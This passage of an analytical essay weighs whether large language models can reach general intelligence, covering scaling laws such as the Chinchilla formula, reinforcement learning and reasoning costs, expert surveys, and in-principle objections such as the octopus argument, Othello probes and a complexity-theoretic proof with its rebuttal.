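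Marcus has the most to gain from a narrow definition of "language model". In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and insists that it is not a pure LLM. After its source code leaked, he pointed to a 3,167-line pattern matcher at its centre, which he describes as classical symbolic AI. In his view, Anthropic wrote it because a neural network is too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right. In a post on X, reproduced by traeai, he calls Claude Code "absolute vindication" of what he argued in 2022, and counts code interpreters, tool use and symbolic harnesses as further support. Lean fits the same argument, since it checks proofs by explicit rules.

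In 2018 he wrote that researchers did not need to abandon deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but should treat it as one tool among many. His position has therefore changed less than some of his opponents claim when they say he has retreated from calling LLMs the wrong approach altogether. If a code interpreter is the kind of additional tool he meant, he was right that the most useful systems would have one.

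Almost all software consists of explicit rules, including the few lines that pick a token and run the model again. If every such rule counts as symbolic AI, there has never been a pure LLM, and the claim that LLMs need symbolic parts is true by definition. The claim is informative only if it means that the symbolic part does some of the reasoning. The length of a source file doesn't show whether it does, but engineers could test this by swapping parts. They could put GPT-3 into Claude Code's harness, where it would almost certainly get little done, and put a 2026 model into a minimal harness that only runs commands. If the newer model did nearly as well there as in Claude Code, most of the ability would come from the network.

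Credit for the Riemann proof divides differently. Lean could confirm each step, but it had existed for years without anyone using it to prove the hypothesis, and what was new was Claude. Without Lean, however, mathematicians would have had to check 250,000 pages themselves, by Marcus's estimate. Marcus gives much of the credit to Alpöge, who guided the work. That may be fair, but a critic who credits the symbolic code for one success and the human for another should say in advance what success would count in favour of the network.

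Chollet did say something like this in advance. He told Patel in 2024 that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks that were new relative to its training data. Later that year, OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC. Chollet, quoted on Willison's weblog, accepted that o3 overcame LLMs' trouble with novelty but classed it as "deep learning-guided program search". By "programs" he meant chains of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out in ordinary language. A defender of LLMs can therefore reply that a language model met Chollet's condition by writing text, and Chollet can reply that it did so by searching for programs, as he had recommended. They disagree more about what to call o3 than about what it did. Chollet also did not think o3 was close to human intelligence. In January 2025, in another post Willison quotes, he wrote that passing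 the first ARC test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much.

### What researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

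That supports only the "not enough" reading, because a researcher who thought LLMs just needed a better memory could have given the same answer as one who wanted to start again. The question also covered all current approaches, but Live Science reported it as a question about LLMs and put "dead end" in its headline. AAAI's panel of 24 researchers listed as an open question whether human-level reasoning would need breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic methods.

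Another result seems to favour additions. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% put it at half or more. But only about 55% of the respondents took the questions on reasoning, so that is roughly 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. It is also unclear how the share should be measured, since it could be by lines of code, computing time or something else. In the same set of questions, only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so some respondents evidently had a loose idea of "symbolic".

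Two-thirds of the sample gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Academics have less of a stake in the big labs' success, but they see less of the labs' unpublished work, and some have rival methods to promote. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents.

The survey's age matters more. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarises the weaknesses the panel saw, including poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. Agents have since finished day-long software tasks, which weakens the complaint about planning. The survey also predates the proofs of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the same people think now.

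### Whether a new paradigm would take long

People who think AGI needs a new paradigm often conclude that it must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take.

He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. One simple version of the rule reproduces his figures:

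chance that the next advance arrives within x years = x ÷ (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old, so an advance of the same size has an even chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three (3 ÷ 12). If AGI needs an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010 (16 years earlier), the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Many people who expect LLMs to become AGI give similar dates. So on his account, a critic of LLMs still has reason to worry about AGI arriving in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

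Alexander answers two objections. The first is that the easy discoveries may be gone, and he replies that the number of researchers has grown enormously and AI is beginning to help them. The second is that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and he replies that most of that time went on building up computing power, which labs now have. This second answer is weaker for a system that has to learn by acting in the physical world, because more chips will not make its physical actions any faster.

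The same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance like the transformer, and more than 48 years for one like deep learning. A one-in-four chance of AGI within five years is a good reason to prepare for it, but believers in LLMs go further and expect it by then.

The result depends heavily on how far back the field went wrong. Alexander thinks AGI will probably use deep learning, because the brain is itself a neural network. Someone who rejects that could count from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that Alexander dates to 1967. Then t is 59, and the 25% point moves out to nearly twenty years. The critics' dispute with the labs is largely about which date is right, and the law doesn't determine that.

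A bigger gap in the argument is that another advance as large as the transformer may not be the one AGI requires. If the critics are right, deep learning and the transformer were not enough, and the field might need two or three more advances of that size. Alexander shows that AGI could arrive soon even if LLMs don't lead to it, but a single interval between past discoveries is weak evidence of how soon.

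He also argues, without relying on Lindy's Law, that labs have no reason to risk another approach while bigger models keep getting better. If progress stops, he expects labs to spend a few confused months trying proposals they "already have lying around" and then resume scaling. This assumes that somebody will have developed good proposals by then.

### Whether LLMs crowd out better ideas

Chollet thinks the success of LLMs has made that less likely. In the interview with Patel, he said OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, because it had led the leading labs to stop publishing their research and because the excitement about LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He said progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, when far fewer people worked on AI, because they were exploring more directions. His co-founder at ARC Prize, Mike Knoop,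 added that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and Google's on Gemini gave no technical detail, although open publication had produced the transformer.

Economists call this lock-in, where people stay with an inferior technology because changing is expensive. Russell told Live Science that AI companies have spent too much to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down". Voss and Jovanović describe how incentives could cause lock-in without anyone making a bad decision. Academics need publications and companies need impressive demonstrations, and both can get them by improving scores on existing benchmarks. An early version of a truly general system would do badly on those benchmarks, so its builders would struggle to raise money.

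An essay in The Atlantic in July 2026 called generative AI an engineering disaster. That is a different complaint, because a badly engineered technology might still lead to AGI, and good engineering would not stop a technology from crowding out something better.

The obvious reply is that LLMs won because they worked, and Voss and Jovanović provide some of the evidence. They favour cognitive architectures, which try to build in all the main parts of a mind, but report that decades of research have not produced one with enough commercial promise to be widely adopted. They blame inefficient designs and a lack of deep theory as well as a lack of money. For most of that time, LLMs did not exist and so could not have competed for funds.

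Chollet's own contest also suggests that work on LLMs can produce the alternatives he wants. ARC Prize should have helped new ideas compete with big companies, because it offered over a million dollars, limited the computing power entrants could use and required winners to publish. Yet when Chollet launched it, he described Cole's approach, which Cole had built on a language model, as the state of the art. Cole's retraining step was a new idea, so Chollet can fairly say that plain LLMs were not enough.

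Publication did not stop completely either. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1, and AAAI's report cites that paper.

Money and talent have concentrated on LLMs, so some good ideas have probably gone without funding. But Chollet's figure of five to ten years also assumes that a better approach was within reach and that researchers would have found it, and he offered no calculation for either. It would be much stronger evidence of lock-in if a rival method beat LLMs at small scale, for the same money, and still could not attract investment.

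## Whether larger models and more computation are enough

LLMs attracted so much of the field's money partly because researchers could predict, before training a bigger model, roughly how much better it would be. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers scale up its parameters, training text and computation. Some researchers concluded that scaling alone would be enough to reach AGI. In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (quoted in Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*).

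### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and fitted what became the best-known version:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
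- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is".
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, a and b are constants that make the formula fit the data.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so making both the model and the text ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation.

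| | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| 10 times more of each | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.814 |
| 100 times more of each | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.0174 | 0.0449 | 1.752 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.123, or about 6%. The probability the model typically assigns to the true next token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5%.

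Each tenfold increase in both model size and data divides the size term by about 2.2 and the data term by about 1.9, whatever the starting point. This constant ratio makes the relationship a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Returns also diminish. The second tenfold increase lowers the loss by about half as much as the first and needs a hundred times as many extra operations, so the reduction per extra operation is about 200 times smaller.

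The published constants are less exact than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), of the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. With their constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.088 instead of 0.123, and the floor E rises from 1.69 to 1.817. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.814 after that increase, which is below the corrected floor and so unreachable for a model of any size under the corrected formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the models used to fit it. The formula is therefore good evidence that loss falls with scale, but weak evidence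 of where it will level off.

### What a lower loss does for ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose a correct solution to a problem is 1,000 tokens long, and the model gives the decisive token a probability of 1%. If further training raises that to 90%, the average loss over the solution falls by only 0.0045, but the model goes from almost always missing the step to usually finding it. Loss can also fall because a model has learned something that may not be useful to anyone, such as the standard wording of legal notices.

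Scaling can keep making a model much more useful even as the reductions in loss get smaller. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will do so about 60% of the time. Neither critics nor defenders of scaling can tell from the loss curve alone whether abilities are flattening or whether a particular ability will appear.

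Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that developers do to a model afterwards. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which compares models' losses with their scores on an index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
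|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

### Three premises against scaling

The critics' case against relying on scale developed between 2022 and 2025. It has three premises:

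1. Each further improvement takes much more computation than the last.
2. The supply of human text is finite, so developers cannot keep adding data.
3. Some of the errors that remain are of a kind that size does not cure.

Critics conclude from these premises that scaling alone will stop short of AGI. The Chinchilla formula supports the premise about diminishing returns, but the conclusion also requires that improvement become unaffordable before a model reaches AGI. The formula can't show whether that will happen, because nobody knows what loss an AGI would have.

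Under the formula, making a network larger can reduce its loss only so far if the amount of text stays fixed. An infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.853, which is worse than the 1.814 predicted for a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times the text. By one of the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens. Even in 2022, their training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Developers can repeat text, but the model learns less from each further pass.

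Training on synthetic text is another option, though it does not always help. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites anonymous employees who said that OpenAI pretrained a model called Orion on synthetic data and found it too similar to earlier models.

Developers who run short of new text may be able to make up part of the shortage by improving the text they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public datasets and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that newer data cut the computation needed to reach the same test results by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla's, so the figures may not hold for leading models.

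In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued for the premise about errors. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about someone who accidentally pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and cited a Google paper that found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. Later that year, in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, he identified unreliability and trouble with unusual circumstances as the lasting problems.

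Single examples are weak evidence for this premise. A later model may get the juice right without being reliable in general, and a large model that makes a silly mistake may still make far fewer of them. An error rate that stays level as models grow would support the premise. Marcus cited research of this kind, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. The proofs of 2026 show that mathematical reasoning has since improved, although developers had added far more than size to the models behind them.

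### From ridicule to disappointment

Marcus also warned in his essay that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. Several leaders of the field mocked the essay. Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." LeCun joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. By 2025, however, LeCun was saying that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI.

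By late 2024, there were reports that the largest training runs were producing smaller gains than companies had hoped for. Altman responded, "There is no wall." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a speech that the scaling laws "are not physical laws", much as Marcus had written.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post from that year, the model took nearly ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and OpenAI planned to withdraw it from its developer service within months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes widespread disappointment. xAI's Grok 3 used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2, but when Marcus tried it, it confidently described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened.

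GPT-4.5 did better in Anthropic's figures than its reputation suggests. It scored ten points above GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run probably helped, though the two models' later training may also have differed. It compared poorly with OpenAI's own o1, which was already on sale and scored higher with no improvement in pretraining loss over GPT-4o. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that "pre-training isn't dead" and would become worthwhile again once the easy gains in reasoning ran out. On this account, bigger models were still improving, but labs stopped building much bigger ones for a while because they had found a cheaper way to make progress.

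GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and also disappointed many people. It was a poor test of scaling, however, because it was trained with less computation than GPT-4.5, according to outside estimates.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, partly agreed with the critics. He told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. But he said the data for pretraining was "very clearly finite", and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He dated the "age of scaling" to roughly 2020–2025 and thought the field needed new ideas again, "just with big computers".

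### Paying for practice and for longer answers

Most of the progress in this period came from reinforcement learning and from letting models write more before they answer. Reinforcement learning partly gets around the shortage of text, because the model produces its own attempts and an automatic check grades them. But developers then need a supply of problems with checkable answers, and Sutskever had heard that all the companies had teams working on new problems.

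The returns diminish here too. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the charts OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more computation spent on answering, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take roughly two such increases, or 10,000 times more training computation.

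Sutskever's explanation of this training helps show why it takes so much computation. A model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it produces an answer, and in the simplest method it learns nothing until someone or something grades that answer. That single grade is then applied to every step, good or bad.

Ord also pointed out that companies can spread the cost of training over all their users but must pay for each long answer. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts this but expects the burden to shrink, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to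 about a third in eight months. Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, since OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its charts and better training methods can make the curve much steeper. Both objections are reasonable, but neither gives a better estimate of the returns at the largest scales.

In February 2025, Marcus expected longer reasoning to help with some kinds of problems "at least for a while". He thought it would probably not be enough to rescue generative AI, because companies were demonstrating it only in mathematics and coding, where they could produce huge amounts of verified data.

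Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability. On those three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, which is evidence against the view that progress has stalled. But the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

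### Pretraining in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

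Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The fall from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76 took less than two years, when at the old rate it would have taken over five. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took these figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving, and it is hard to disagree.

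There is reason for caution, because a company can lower its model's loss on code by training on more code, which need not make the model better at anything else. Kaplan also points out that each lab tests its models on its own code, so only the trends are comparable. But Anthropic's trend is also downward. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

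It is less clear that size caused the improvement. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train. That is less than 170 times Chinchilla's computation, after four years in which models went from unreliable arithmetic to original proofs. Pachocki thinks a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he credits the recent fall at least partly to new methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who likewise sees more efficient use of computation, rather than the amount used, as a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The 2026 figures therefore refute the claim that pretraining had stopped producing gains, but they do not show that the methods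 of 2022 would have produced the same improvement with more chips.

### Whether the critics were right

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose an estimated 52% as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading private models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining loss.

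Every leading lab changed its methods, and the resulting models owe a great deal to the change. This counts against the view that AGI required only larger pretraining runs. Marcus was right that companies would need more than additional data and chips, and he said so when it was unpopular. The same evidence supports the majority in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling would yield AGI. But nobody has tested whether pretraining alone could have done so, because labs found cheaper ways to improve their models before they had taken it to its limit.

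"Hitting a wall" was wrong as a forecast about progress. Marcus's essay came out eight months before ChatGPT and warned that deep learning might already be near a point of diminishing returns. A reader who believed it would have expected far less than what followed. His 2025 doubts about longer reasoning also look too pessimistic, at least for mathematics and software. Altman's "There is no wall" better predicted what models would soon be able to do, but it did not address the reports about pretraining that had prompted it.

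Defenders of scaling can add that reinforcement learning and longer answers also use more computation, so adding computation worked even if making models ever larger did not. This is partly right, since both methods improve with more computation. But researchers had to invent them first, and Sutskever hesitated to call the change scaling at all, because finding a more productive way to use computers is also research.

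How far this approach can go depends largely on how much models improve at work that no program can grade, such as running a business or judging a philosophical argument. If they began to improve as quickly there as they have in mathematics, little of the critics' case against scaling would remain. Epoch AI could not determine in its report whether this had happened, because it lacked suitable tests outside mathematics and programming that covered enough generations of models.

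## Arguments that text prediction cannot produce general intelligence even in principle

Some critics argue that the way LLMs are trained prevents them from ever being generally intelligent. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they assert. Some assert that no computer could produce human-level language, as the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems implies. Others assert that a computer could do it but would take impractically long, that a neural network cannot represent the right procedure, or that it could represent the procedure but never learn it from a realistic amount of data. Still others assert that using language is not a computational process at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments depend on claims about learning, including some that seem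 to be about something else.

### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, and illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict each person's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them.

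The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies with general praise, and the islander makes sense of the reply. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Applied to AGI, the argument has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, which people use the expressions to communicate.
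2. A language model trains only on expressions.
3. No learner can work out a relation from one side of it.
4. General intelligence requires a grasp of meaning.

The first three lead to Bender and Koller's conclusion, which Guerzhoy quotes, that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". The fourth needs a separate defence, because a system could meet the economic or behavioural definition of AGI without understanding anything in this sense.

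A year later, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random), describing them as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Much of their paper concerns other problems with large models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their training text.

Guerzhoy takes "stochastic parrot" as a comparison with n-gram models, older language models that predict the next word by counting which words followed the last few in the training text. An n-gram model can't add two arbitrary numbers, because it can only repeat continuations it has already seen. LLMs would have severe limits if they worked this way, but a transformer computes with its whole input, and researchers have trained even small ones to do arithmetic. Bender and her co-authors could answer that their point was about meaning, not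 mechanism, but then the phrase would add little to the octopus thought experiment.

The third premise is the weakest. Given only a table of the distances between a few hundred unnamed cities, someone who had never seen a map of the region could work out the layout, apart from which way it faces and whether it is a mirror image. A map is the best explanation of the distances, even though the table doesn't contain one. Similarly, people write about a shared world, and a network might predict their text better by representing that world. The example also partly supports Bender and Koller, because nothing in the table indicates that the points are cities.

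Bender and Koller made a testable prediction after GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, failed to sensibly complete the prompt "Three plus five equals". They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". Within months, GPT-3 could do such sums. Guerzhoy suggests that either GPT-2 was too small or a model can learn something like a model of the world from text. Either explanation counts against the prediction. A current LLM would also give sensible advice about the bear, because its training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

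### Boards and maps inside a network

The strongest reply to the octopus argument comes from research on the internal activity of trained networks. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello. Each transcript was a list of moves, such as "D3", and the network's only task was to predict a legal next move. It was given no rules and no picture of a board. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts a fact from another network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of about 1.7%. For a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network, the error rate was about 26%.

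A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To check, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity to represent a board with one piece flipped. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. So the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

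Researchers have since found similar things in full-sized language models. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, though the sentence never named the state. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

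Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* to what people conclude from such findings. They mainly criticize a 2023 article by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that went viral for claiming LLMs had learned literal maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark had used probes on Meta's Llama 2 to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They later toned down the claim.

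Altmeyer and colleagues fed a small, untrained neural network data about places in ten countries, including noisy versions of their coordinates, along with many random values. A probe on this network also produced a rough but recognisable map. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard data-summarising technique much older than modern AI, to the interest rates on US government bonds. The two main components closely followed the average level of the rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists use to judge the health of the economy. Nobody thinks that this technique understands economics, so Altmeyer and colleagues argue that finding meaningful patterns inside a model can't count as evidence of AGI.

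They are right about AGI, because a network can represent the positions of the pieces on an Othello board or locate Lyon on a map without being generally intelligent. Their examples are also a good reason to compare every probe's results with those from an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did.

But the untrained network is a weak answer to the evidence about meaning, because Altmeyer and colleagues put the coordinates into its input and their probe simply recovered them. Llama 2 received only a place name, so it had to have learned the location in training. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that its training text probably contained coordinates, or facts closely correlated with them. That may well be so, but it only explains how the model learned where places are. Their experiments also don't include a test like the one on the Othello network, where changing the representation changed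 the behaviour to match.

Othello is an unusually easy case, however, because a list of moves determines the position of every piece, which no amount of text could do for everything in the world. The experiments show that a network can learn about a hidden situation from sequences of symbols, which refutes the third premise as a general rule. They don't show how much of the world a model can learn this way.

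A critic can still argue that a model has no contact with actual bears, and that whatever it represents is not meaning. Guerzhoy classes this as a category-error argument, one claiming that LLMs are the wrong kind of thing to understand language, however well they use it. This version may be correct, but it no longer predicts any failure. It also doesn't apply to every model. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning if it also trained on images, or on computer code paired with its expected output. Leading models now train on both.

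### A proof that learning human behaviour takes too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical proof intended to show that learning to behave like a human is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. For example, if each extra bit of input doubles the work, a problem of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰ steps.

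They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She wants a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning. With a reasonable probability, she has to find a program for which

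chance that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that would be appropriate in situation s, and n measures the size of the situations. If there are 1,000 possible replies and 10 would be appropriate, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time, so the program has to do slightly better than 1%. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than one divided by some power of n. If a program cannot meet even this very low standard, it cannot perform at human level.

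The hardness result comes from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Given a way to draw examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, the task is to determine which of two cases holds. Either a short and efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this task is intractable if, as most experts believe, there is no fast method for a large class of hard problems known as NP, even with the help of random choices.

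Van Rooij and colleagues' argument then runs as follows:

1. Building human-like AI from data means solving AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently.
3. Nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, if the assumption about NP is true.

The argument for the second premise imagines giving Dr. Ingenia's learning method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and testing the program it produces on fresh examples. The program would beat a coin toss if and only if a perfect predictor exists. The learning method would thus solve a problem that has no efficient solution, so no such method can exist.

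Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". They do not reject the idea that human thought is a form of computation, and they want cognitive scientists to use computation to develop theories of the mind. They oppose "makeism", their term for the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it.

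### What the proof assumes about the data

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains why the second premise fails. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour. The proof applies that method to any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including ones that have nothing to do with people, although the method was never assumed to work on those. The informal argument uses D to mean human behaviour, while the formal one uses it to mean almost any data.

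If D can be almost anything, the theorem is correct but proves only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. For instance, a cryptographic hash function uses a fixed procedure to turn a message into a string of bits designed to look random. A computer can quickly produce millions of examples, but no known learning method will find the pattern.

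Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Every step still works, so the proof would also rule out learning to classify ImageNet, which neural networks did over a decade ago. It would even rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which a beginner could program in a few lines.

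Real data is much easier to learn from because it has structure. Photographs contain edges and surfaces, and chess games follow the rules of chess. A learning method can exploit this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for certain kinds of pattern first. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed to look for the same local features anywhere in a picture. They would have been useless on hashed messages, but this did not stop them from learning to classify pictures.

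Van Rooij and colleagues also call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr. Ingenia ideal conditions that no engineer has. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring her method to handle data that people would never produce. A problem changed in both ways does not give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

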